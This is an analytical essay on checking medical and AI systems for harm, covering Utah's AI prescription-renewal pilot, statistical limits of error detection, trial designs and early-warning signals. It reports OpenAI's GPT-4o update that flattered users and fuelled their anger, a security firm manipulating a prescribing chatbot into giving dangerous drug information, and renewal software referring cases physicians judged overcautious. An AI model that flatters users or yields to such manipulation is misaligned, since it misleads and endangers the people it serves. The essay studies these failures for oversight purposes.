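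The agreement lists 192 drugs, including contraceptives and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. Besides controlled substances, the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Some drugs for which lab tests matter are still on the list, including the diabetes drug metformin, for which the same memo names kidney tests as relevant, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Dispensing records do not reliably contain the results of such tests.

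In phase one, a physician reviews the software's decisions for the first 250 patients before anything reaches a pharmacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported the rule as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, but the agreement has no such rule. The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, so a per-class rule would require review of 2,250 prescriptions. Only five of the drugs are in the class that prevents blood clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the first 250 patients would be renewing one of these.

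The state and the company agreed to track how often the software approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. They set no level that any of these rates must reach before phase two begins. The state has said only that the software must first show consistent safety.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the fullest account of the state's results for the first five months. When the software recommended a renewal, the first physician agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result (TechTarget, *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*), and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the software instead referred a case to a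 physician, the physician considered the referral appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious the other 31%.

The 91% figure better shows how the software compares with a single physician, because only the queried cases got a second opinion, which could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Since the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, the first physician agreed with it in about 85% of all cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). If "overcautious" means that the physician would have renewed, software that approved every request would have matched the physicians' decisions about 74% of the time. The software is clearly doing some useful sorting, but its agreement rate is high partly because most requests were fine.

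Agreement can also miss errors, because the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, the software and the physician can agree on a dangerous renewal. In slides for the licensing board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, but two physicians reading the same incomplete file can both be wrong. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot in March for having no plan for independent evaluation, and the state has since started one.

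### What a clean record would rule out

If the reviewers had found no errors, then by the rule of three, 250 cases would rule out an error rate above about 1.2%, and 1,250 would rule out one above 0.24%. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. Among 20,000 patients, those rates would affect 240 and 48 people, respectively. Software that wrongly renewed one prescription in 500 would have a 61% chance of making no errors in 250 cases, and an 8% chance of making none in 1,250.

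Those limits are optimistic because a wrong renewal can occur only when the software recommends renewal, which it did in 72% of cases. That leaves about 180 relevant cases from 250 patients and about 900 from 1,250, which raises the limits on wrong renewals to 1.7% and 0.33%. If reviewers notice only four in five errors, the limits rise to 2.1% and 0.42%.

The evidence on error rates is much weaker for risky drugs. If requests were spread evenly across drugs, about 33 of the first 1,250 patients would be taking a drug that prevents blood clots, and 33 cases without an error would rule out only error rates above about 9%. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number of reviewed cases for each class of risky drug, as the rule reported by Becker's would have done.

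Neither of the first two phases could reveal a moderate rise in deaths. At a baseline mortality of 1% a year, 0.6 deaths would be expected among 250 patients with a 90-day supply. Their death rate would have to rise about sevenfold for a count of deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. With 1,250 patients, the rate would have to more than triple. Even following 20,000 patients for a year would reliably reveal only a rise of about a fifth or more.

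The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware", but it does not require anyone to count deaths. A patient who dies at home will not file a complaint, and the family may have no reason to connect the death with a renewal.

### Review after the prescription has gone out

In phase two, physicians review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. (Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians check 10% of cases in this phase, which conflicts with the agreement.) The company also starts counting how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from software and send it back, so a rise in their requests could give an early warning.

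The delay before a physician's review now matters because a patient who may not have collected the tablets by the next morning may have taken 30 of them a month later. The agreement sets no deadline, although the Utah Department of Commerce has said that review must come soon after the prescription.

Based on the first-phase results, the software would approve about 14,400 of 20,000 requests. If 3% of these were renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available, about 430 such renewals would go out. Most would probably do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that, in the pilot's early months, Doctronic rated its disagreements with clinicians as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk.

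In phase three, physicians review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month. If a software update made 1% of renewals wrong while the system was handling 2,000 a month, twenty patients a month would get a wrong prescription. A 5% sample would contain 100 renewals and have a 63% chance of including at least one of the errors, while a 10% sample would have an 87% chance. The reviewer would still have to recognise the error, and somebody would have to see that it was part of a pattern. Sampling blood thinners more heavily than allergy tablets would catch more of the dangerous errors for the same amount of work.

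Utah has not proposed fully independent use, in which nobody routinely reviews individual decisions, since phase three keeps the monthly sample. But Stanford Law School describes a harm that neither sampling nor agreement rates would reveal. Physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. If patients can renew online in a few minutes, they may stop coming, and more cancers and heart disease could go unnoticed even if every renewal is correct. Doctronic's limit on the number of renewals without a visit reduces this risk, but only a comparison of patients' health with and without the service could measure it.

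### What outsiders noticed

Several of the pilot's problems surfaced outside the planned reviews. Mindgard, a security firm, manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous drug information, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026). The test exposed weaknesses that ordinary patients' requests would rarely trigger. It does not show that the pilot would have issued a dangerous prescription, because the state runs the pilot separately from that chatbot and says that hard stops prevent the dispensing of controlled substances.

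The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live. In an April letter asking for its immediate suspension, the board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, which was a reasonable answer about phase one but did not settle whether the later phases would be safe. The American College of Physicians raised this issue in its own letter, saying that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

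Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the AI policy office proposed changes that answered some of the doctors' concerns. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly objected to particular drugs. The office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The software would ask patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots, about bleeding before every refill and pass any worrying answer to a physician. Patients on these drugs would also need a physician visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. People taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of their first refill.

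Doctors could have raised all of this before launch by reading the drug list. Physicians and pharmacists did review it then, and the state removed several drugs on their advice, but flecainide stayed on the list.

To address the missing medical records, the office considered allowing renewals only for patients who shared their records or accepted a free video visit. It instead recommended the weaker step of having Doctronic ask why a patient refused and record the reason. The strict rule would have excluded some people without a regular doctor, whom the pilot is meant to help. But the office acknowledged in its memo that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

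In August 2026, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in phase one. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that Utah had kept the programme and dropped two drugs, but did not give its phase. The agreement, signed in October 2025, lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, so the pilot would have needed that extension to continue beyond late October 2026.

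Utah has changed how it starts such pilots. Nolla Health, whose software prescribes acne creams and gels, met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. A physician approves prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 400 every week, and then checks at least 10% each month. Five hundred cases without an error would rule out only an error rate above 0.6%, but a wrong acne cream is much less likely to kill someone than a wrong blood thinner. Two other new pilots, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

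### A faulty version that passed its tests

Staged release fails if the tests at each stage measure the wrong thing. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT for about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI published an explanation of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

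OpenAI had run the model through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and through safety tests aimed mainly at serious misuse, and the results looked good. It had then given the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it when their ratings and usage were compared with those of people on the old version. Some expert testers who had chatted with the model at length said its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because the test results and user data looked good. It later called this the wrong decision.

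The comparison with the old version had a control group and real users, but the faulty version still scored better because people tend to rate flattery highly. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Users' preference for flattery probably also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it believes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

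By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version had been in general use for about four days. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates before release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. This last change matters most, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had before launch.

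### How to stop without causing harm

OpenAI could withdraw its update in a day because the old version was ready to run. Stopping a medical system is harder because patients still need the service it provided.

In Utah, either the state or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. The agreement contains no plan for patients who are mid-treatment. They would have at most 30 to 90 days' supply, and many would have no obvious other prescriber. The AI policy office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and notes that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Some of the drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, and one who abruptly stops long-term prednisone may not produce enough natural steroid hormones.

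Utah's pharmacists could cover part of the gap. State rules let them dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the patient is using the drug, the pharmacy has it on file, and it is not a controlled substance. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. This would give most of the patients more time, but each would still need a new prescriber before the refill ran out.

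Halting the software also requires people to take over its work. If 20,000 patients each renew one drug every 90 days, about 220 renewals fall due each day. At five minutes each, they would take more than 18 hours of physician time a day. A health service that had disbanded its refill team could not replace it quickly, and physicians who had spent a year approving the software's recommendations might be slower or less careful without them.

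Someone must also deal with the prescriptions already issued. Doctronic has promised to log every decision, which should let physicians trace the patients affected by a fault, warn them and arrange replacements. If the fault concerns a single drug, the state can remove that drug and leave the rest of the service running. If the cause is unclear, the state can go back to requiring a physician to approve every renewal, which protects new patients without cutting off their supply, as long as enough physicians are available.

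The simplest way to keep those physicians available is never to give the software all of the work. If a randomly chosen tenth of patients always had their renewals handled in the ordinary way, the staff would keep their skills and the fallback would be in daily use. Those patients would also serve as a comparison group.

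## Choosing a comparison group that can reveal harm

The cheapest way to estimate baseline mortality is to look at the months before a system arrived, because a hospital already has those records.

### Before and after

A children's hospital in Pittsburgh, hoping to reduce errors and deaths, switched entirely to computerised ordering in six days. Doctors now typed their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them by hand. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) reviewed 1,942 children transferred there from other hospitals over 18 months. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%). At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 would have died, about 21 fewer than did. After adjustment for other influences on mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before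 (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but the hospital had made many other changes at the same time. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006), a letter to the journal, lists them. Staff could no longer send orders before a child arrived. Drugs came from a central pharmacy instead of a satellite one, doctors were further from nurses while writing orders, and staff across the hospital had new roles. Any of these changes could delay the treatment of a critically ill child, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from the software's.

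Seasonal differences can also distort a comparison between 13 months and five months, because only the longer period covers a whole year. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients at Risk*, a Korean evaluation of AI monitoring on hospital wards, compared a winter without the software to the following winter with it. This removes the usual difference between winter and summer, though one winter can still be worse than the next.

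A hospital in Seattle installed the same ordering system and saw no change in deaths in its children's intensive care unit over the next 13 months (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006, *Computerized provider order entry implementation*). Before starting, its leaders had worked with leaders at the Pittsburgh hospital to find out what had gone wrong there. They prepared standard sets of orders to save typing, kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and urged doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

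Seven experts who reviewed the two apparently contradictory studies for *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) called them "almost non-comparable" because they differed in design and in how the hospitals introduced the software. The way it was introduced probably made ordering dangerous in Pittsburgh and safe in Seattle. Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) also stressed workflow and organisation in *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation"*, and warned that such failures were common elsewhere. But neither hospital had a control group, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

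The Pittsburgh hospital could have acted before anyone established the cause. About three of the transferred children would ordinarily have died each month. By the formula for a known baseline, a count of their deaths would have reliably shown a rise this large after roughly eight to ten excess deaths, or about two months. But someone would have had to count deaths in that group as they happened, and the researchers analyzed them afterwards. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, told Relias Media that hospital software needs quality control, as medicines do.

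### When deaths fall

A before-and-after study has the same weakness whether deaths rise or fall, though people tend to question it only when they rise. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a 2026 study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals. The hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, a model built into the record software of the American company Epic. It recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and age, and alerts a rapid response team when the score is high enough. The death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterward.

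Part of that fall probably reflects a change in the patients. The raw figures amount to 24% lower odds of death, while the researchers' risk-adjusted figure is 18%. Adjustment can only account for differences the hospitals recorded. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed how they called for help, and the researchers credit the whole package of changes for the benefit. RWJBarnabas was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system during this period and was due to finish in October 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

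Counting deaths only among high-risk patients can also make a system appear to save lives when it doesn't. Suppose a hospital's index flags 1,000 patients and 231 of them die. The hospital then starts recording vital signs more often, so the index also picks up brief dips in 331 milder cases, of whom 17 die. The death rate among flagged patients drops from 23.1% to 18.6%, even though no lives were saved. There is no evidence that this happened at RWJBarnabas, and risk adjustment would remove some of the effect. Counting deaths among all admitted patients would avoid the problem, but any real benefit would be harder to detect among so many low-risk patients.

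Still, the study gives some support for a benefit. The response teams visited high-risk patients more often (in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%), as we would expect if the system saves lives. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a similar system with a better comparison. They compared patients at hospitals with active alerts to patients who would have triggered an alert at hospitals still waiting for the system. Deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the alerts (adjusted relative risk 0.84, interval 0.78 to 0.90). Because some hospitals were always waiting, a general improvement in care over the years is a less likely explanation, but the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

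Some comparison groups can't reveal harm. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a one-year study, 2,906 ward patients triggered an alert. The researchers compared the 1,409 whom clinicians reassessed or treated within 24 hours with the rest, whom they called "usual care". Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group, at 1.06% against 2.07%. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would be counted under usual care and make the alerts look good. The comparison also could not show whether the alerts themselves were distracting staff and causing deaths, because every patient in both groups had triggered one.

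A hospital that has already turned its system on everywhere can still compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method, called regression discontinuity, on four wards that used the Epic index. RWJBarnabas sends its red alert at a score of 60, and a patient whose score peaks at 59 is probably about as ill as one whose score peaks at 60. If deaths jump at the threshold, the alert is the likely cause. The method applies only to patients near the threshold, and there may be too few of them for a count of deaths to be informative.

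### Randomising patients, clinicians or hospitals

Randomising individual patients removes most of these difficulties. A bad winter, a new pharmacy or a change in who gets admitted affects both groups alike, so any difference in deaths beyond chance must come from the intervention. It also yields the most information per patient. But the same staff often treat both groups. A doctor who learns from alerts about one patient may apply the lesson to a patient in the control group, and this contamination can mask a benefit or a harm.

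Harm can also spread to the control group. If an alert about one patient pulls a nurse away from a control patient in the next bed, the control patient may die as a result. A trial that randomises patients would count that death against ordinary care.

Randomising clinicians, as the Kenyan trial did, keeps each clinician's habits in one group, but colleagues still talk and share clinics, so habits can spread between groups. Randomising whole wards or hospitals prevents nearly all of this spread, but these cluster-randomised trials need many more patients because people treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes.

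The number of patients has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is zero, the hospital makes no difference and there is no penalty. If ρ is one, everyone in a hospital has the same outcome, and 500 patients tell the researchers no more than one.

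In a trial with 20 hospitals and 500 patients in each, where 10% of patients usually die, a ρ of 0.01 means that hospitals' death rates typically differ from the average by about three percentage points, a plausible amount. The multiplier is 1 + 499 × 0.01, or 5.99, so the trial's 10,000 patients carry as much information as about 1,670 individually randomised patients. If the trial randomised patients individually, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deaths from 10% to 11.7%. If it randomised hospitals, the death rate would have to reach about 14.5% for the same chance of detection.

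The researchers would need more hospitals, because enrolling more patients at the same ones hardly helps. Ten times as many patients would add only about 17% more information, since each hospital can provide no more information than 1/ρ independent patients would, which is 100 here.

Contamination often increases the number of patients needed by less than cluster randomisation does. If a quarter of an alert's effect leaks into the control group, an individually randomised trial needs about 1.8 times as many patients to detect the remaining difference (1/0.75²), far less than the sixfold increase above. When harm may spread from patient to patient, however, a cluster trial can detect that harm in a way that an individually randomised trial could not, however many patients it enrolled. Smaller clusters reduce the number of extra patients needed. A trial summarised in NEJM Journal Watch randomised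 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to have or not have an early-warning algorithm based on nurses' notes. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with the algorithm and 0.95% without it.

### Random order, and a random group left out

Hospitals that have decided to adopt a system often refuse to be in a control group. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this problem by introducing the system at every hospital, but in random order. Suppose six hospitals start without it and one switches over each month from the second month. In the fourth month, three have it and three do not, so researchers can compare the two groups in the same season. They can also compare each hospital with its own past, which reduces the precision lost by randomizing hospitals instead of individual patients. They must adjust for the calendar month, because patients with the system come mostly from later months and any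 general trend would otherwise look like an effect of the system.

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a protocol for a stepped-wedge trial of an AI system that predicts cardiac arrest. The trial should give a much firmer answer than sorting patients by whether clinicians responded. RWJBarnabas, which tried its system at one hospital before extending it to ten more, could have drawn lots for the order of the rollout with little extra effort.

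The design is less suited to catching harm, because hospitals keep switching to the system on schedule while the evidence is still coming in. A monitoring committee needs the power to pause the rollout while it reviews the deaths. Slow harms, such as cancers that doctors find late, are especially hard to detect, because few hospitals may still be without the system for comparison when those deaths begin.

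After a rollout, the only fair comparison left is a random group without the system, such as a tenth of patients kept on ordinary renewals. In a service with a million patients and a baseline mortality of 1%, about 1,000 people in that group would die each year, enough to detect a rise of about 10% within a year. By then the software would have caused about 900 deaths among the other patients, so the group can't replace earlier checks, but it remains useful each time the developer changes the software. If the software instead cut deaths by a tenth, about 100 people in the comparison group would die in the year who could have lived, and a health service that learned of such a benefit would have to end the comparison.

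### The Yale kidney-alert trial

In a New England trial of simple pop-up alerts for acute kidney injury, a possible harm stayed hidden until the end despite a good control group. Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients, and staff record fewer than half the cases. Many American health systems and Britain's National Health Service had therefore introduced automatic alerts with little evidence that they helped patients.

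Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for the condition at six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System. Mutter, Martin and colleagues (2019) had already published the design in *Electronic Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury Amelioration (ELAIA-1)*. The record software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and randomly assigned each patient who had one to an alert group or a comparison group. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician's assistant opened the patient's record. It offered to add the diagnosis to the patient's list of problems and linked to a set of tests, but it gave no advice on treatment. In the comparison group, the software logged an alert that nobody saw. The researchers randomised patients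 because seven different clinicians had a typical patient's record open to them, and they enlarged the trial by 20% to allow for contamination between the groups.

Between March 2018 and December 2019 the trial enrolled 6,030 patients. Within 14 days, 21.3% of those with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, interval 0.93 to 1.13). Overall, the alert had no detectable effect, but the result changes when deaths are split by type of hospital. In the table, the numbers for teaching hospitals are the totals minus the numbers for the other hospitals.

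| Hospitals | Deaths with alert | Deaths without alert | Compared with the rate without alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 28 fewer |
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 27 more |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | 1 fewer |

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 26 more patients died with the alert than without it, or about 27 more after adjusting for the slightly different group sizes. The relative risk was 1.82, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.72, which corresponds to about 9 to 44 excess deaths. At the teaching hospitals, fewer patients died with the alert, and the difference was about as large, so the two differences cancelled out in the total.

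### What the monitors could have seen

An outside monitoring board reviewed the trial four times, including one formal interim analysis when half the patients had enrolled. None of these reviews separated the results by hospital. The hospitals had guidelines to stop the trial if the interim analysis gave a P value of 0.005 or less for harm. (A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the alert had no effect.) They could also stop for their own reasons.

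By the end of the trial, the difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals had a P value of 0.003, below that threshold. The trial's main outcome, a combination of death, dialysis or worse kidney injury, occurred in 24.3% of patients there with the alert and 16.3% without it. The P value for this difference was 0.006, just above the threshold. A board that watched only the main outcome would not have stopped the trial, even if it had looked at all the data from these two hospitals alone.

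A separate analysis of the non-teaching hospitals at the halfway point would probably have missed the differences in both deaths and the combined outcome. With half the patients and the same death rates, there would have been about 30 deaths with the alert and 16 or 17 without it, for a P value of about 0.04. The P value for the combined outcome would have been about 0.05. In a random half of the patients, the P value would reach 0.005 only about one time in six for deaths and one time in nine for the combined outcome. The actual chances may have been lower, because the non-teaching hospitals started after the first hospitals and may have enrolled less than half of their patients by then.

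A breakdown by hospital could still have prompted the board to look again a few months later, though it would also have raised more false alarms. If the board had checked six hospitals and flagged any where harm reached a P value of 0.05, chance alone would have produced at least one flag in about one review in seven. That rate is far too high for a rule that halts a trial, but tolerable for one that only prompts another look.

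### Harm or chance?

There are reasons to think the extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals were due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the hospitals, and they added a formal test for differences between them before any patient at those two sites had entered the trial. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after they saw the results. Their test for any difference in the alert's effect on deaths across all six hospitals gave a P value of 0.05, which is much weaker evidence than the 0.003 for the two non-teaching hospitals. Kidney injury did not explain the deaths, since dialysis and worsening injury contributed little to the difference. It's also hard to believe that a pop-up with no treatment advice nearly doubled mortality.

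Wilson and colleagues consider chance unlikely for several reasons. Adjusting for age, illness and other differences lowered the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not eliminate the increase (interval 1.08 to 2.31). In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of such patients at the two hospitals had died, the same as in the control group. This is useful evidence that the control group was not simply lucky, though it can't rule out bad luck in the alert group. It also suggests that the alerts did not harm control patients by distracting staff. A much weaker reason is that an earlier single-hospital trial by the same team found 7.7% mortality with alerts and 7.1% without, a difference that chance could easily produce.

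The researchers also tried to find out how the alerts might have led to deaths. Clinicians gave more intravenous fluid to patients with the alert, and too much fluid can be dangerous, but neither fluids nor signs of fluid overload explained the deaths. Drugs, consultations with kidney specialists, the seniority of the person who saw the alert, and the number of competing alerts did not explain them either. The researchers could only guess that the alerts distracted staff from more important problems or pressured them into giving unnecessary treatment, while larger hospitals had better safeguards against the resulting mistakes.

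If the alert did raise deaths, the true increase was probably smaller than 82%, because when a group stands out for an extreme result, luck usually explains part of it. The same applies to the apparent benefit at the teaching hospitals. Wilson and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test and rightly say that it is too early to blame non-teaching status.

Later trials have not settled the matter. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested an alert that named drugs a doctor might stop. Among 5,060 patients at four hospitals, 10.0% died with the alert and 11.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect on the combined outcome again varied between hospitals (P = 0.03). In Nanjing, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes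 of Adults*, sent alerts with general treatment advice to clinicians' phones. The alerts changed care a great deal, with 82.6% of patients getting new intravenous fluids against 61.8% in the control group. But 19.9% of the alert group died in hospital, against 17.7% of the control group, and the interval for that difference ran from 1.1 percentage points lower with the alert to 5.4 points higher.

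*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies and found no clear effect on deaths (relative risk 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03). Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to have dialysis, which could reflect either needless or prompt treatment. The result for deaths is good evidence against a large average increase, but an average can hide harm confined to a few hospitals, as the Yale totals did.

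The quality of the comparisons has influenced the debate about these alerts. Li and colleagues reported that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found better patient outcomes, while the three randomised trials were less favourable and two of them found hints of harm in some groups. For deaths alone, however, Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between randomised and other studies.

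Yale University (2025) has approved a further trial with 4,092 patients. To test the original finding, the trial would need to include hospitals like those two and report their deaths separately. About 1,200 patients at such hospitals would give an 80% chance of detecting a 58% rise in deaths, but detecting a 25% rise with the same probability would take about 6,000.

### Randomising people without asking them

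Two ethics boards waived consent for the Yale patients because they judged the alert unlikely to affect patients' welfare, and because telling control patients about their kidney injury would have revealed what the trial was meant to withhold. The board in Nanjing waived consent for similar reasons.

Calling such a trial minimal risk is in tension with the size of the effect it was designed to detect. The Yale researchers made it large enough to detect a fall from 24.5% to 19.6% in the share of patients who died, received dialysis or had worsening injury. An alert that could prevent a fifth of these events must be able to change treatment substantially, and such a change can also cause harm. The boards had good reason to expect more benefit than harm, but no strong evidence that the harm would be small, and the trial was run partly to find that out. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that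 the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect". That is a stronger conclusion than their own cautious interpretation of the deaths, but they were right to call minimal risk an assumption.

The main reply to this objection is that hospitals introduce such software without asking anyone's consent, and then use it on every patient. If the difference in deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals was real, switching the alert on for all 765 patients would have caused about 54 excess deaths instead of 27, with no control group to reveal them. A comparison with death rates from the previous two years could have revealed them, but only if someone had examined those two hospitals separately, and the total for all six would have given them no reason to.

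This argument is strong where a hospital would have adopted the system anyway, as many had with kidney alerts. It is weaker for a system that nobody would use without the trial, because the trial exposes people to a risk they would not otherwise have faced. It also depends on somebody acting on what the trial finds. If nobody examines the control group until the end, the trial protects future patients but not the people taking part.

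Ethics boards can require more protection for patients without making these trials impossible. A hospital could tell all patients on admission that it compares different versions of its software, and let them opt out, without revealing anyone's diagnosis or group. This would respect patients' choices better than not telling them, although those who opt out may differ from those who stay. Boards could also waive consent only if the trial is monitored more closely, with the number of deaths at each hospital checked at every review. Patients who don't know they are in a trial can't leave it or report that they suspect it has harmed them, so they depend entirely on the people who see the results.

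## Measurements that change before deaths do

Even with a good comparison group, a monitor who waits for deaths learns of a harm late. Other measurements change sooner. If an update introduced a fault into the renewal software in the invented pilot, the software's logs and decisions would change first. Physicians would then start reversing more renewals, and some weeks later more patients would go to emergency departments. The table lists the signals in the order they usually change, with rough delays that assume someone is already collecting the data.

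| Signal | What it can detect | Usual delay | Why it can mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System faults and unusual inputs | Crashes, slow replies, missing records, new kinds of patient | Seconds to days | Many changes in inputs are harmless, and some harmful changes leave the inputs as they were | Developer; hospital IT staff |
| Changes in the system's decisions | An update that approves more renewals or raises fewer alerts | Hours to days | The patients may have changed; opposite errors can cancel out in the total | Developer |
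| Human overrides | Decisions that staff think are wrong | Hours to weeks | Staff may ignore good advice or accept bad advice | Developer; clinic |
| Delays in care | Longer visits, queues and waits for treatment | Days to weeks | A longer visit may be a more careful one | Clinic or hospital |
| Near misses and complaints | Errors that somebody noticed | Days to months | People report few errors, and patients may like bad treatment | Clinic's safety staff; pharmacies; developer |
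| Emergency visits and admissions | Serious injury | Weeks to months | Good care can send more people to hospital; people who die at home never arrive | Hospitals; insurers |
| Deaths | Fatal harm of any kind | Weeks to more than a year | Deaths are few, and their causes are hard to establish | Death registries |

### The early signals in Nairobi

Penda Health collected nearly all of these signals in its 2025 quality study, which covered 39,849 visits and preceded the Kenyan randomised trial. The AI Consult tool was available to 57 clinicians and ran in the background for another 49, who did not see its output.

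Soon after launch, the tool's replies slowed as more clinicians used it at once, until they came too late to be useful. Tests before launch had not revealed this. Korom and colleagues report that staff found the problem by sitting with clinicians in every clinic. Engineers then cut the average reply time to under three seconds. A log of reply times would probably have shown the problem within a day.

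A display fault may have had worse consequences. In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after a visit in which the tool issued several red alerts advising oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen at that time, and Penda did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw any.

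Penda tracked whether clinicians acted on the tool's advice by measuring the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The share started at 35–40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so those with the tool were often missing or ignoring its alerts. Managers then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each one how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20% in that group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

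A falling share is good news only if the alerts are accurate. The treatment alerts were informative but missed many errors. Physicians who reviewed the notes found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For the choice of diagnostic tests, error rates were about 30% whatever the colour. Ranking clinicians on this measure also gives them a reason to write whatever produces a green alert.

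The tool lengthened the median visit from 13.0 to 16.4 minutes. Clinicians seem to have spent the extra time on alerts, and they made fewer errors in those visits, so the patients they saw probably didn't get worse care. But in a clinic with no spare staff, visits that are a quarter longer make queues longer, which delays care for any very sick patient who is waiting.

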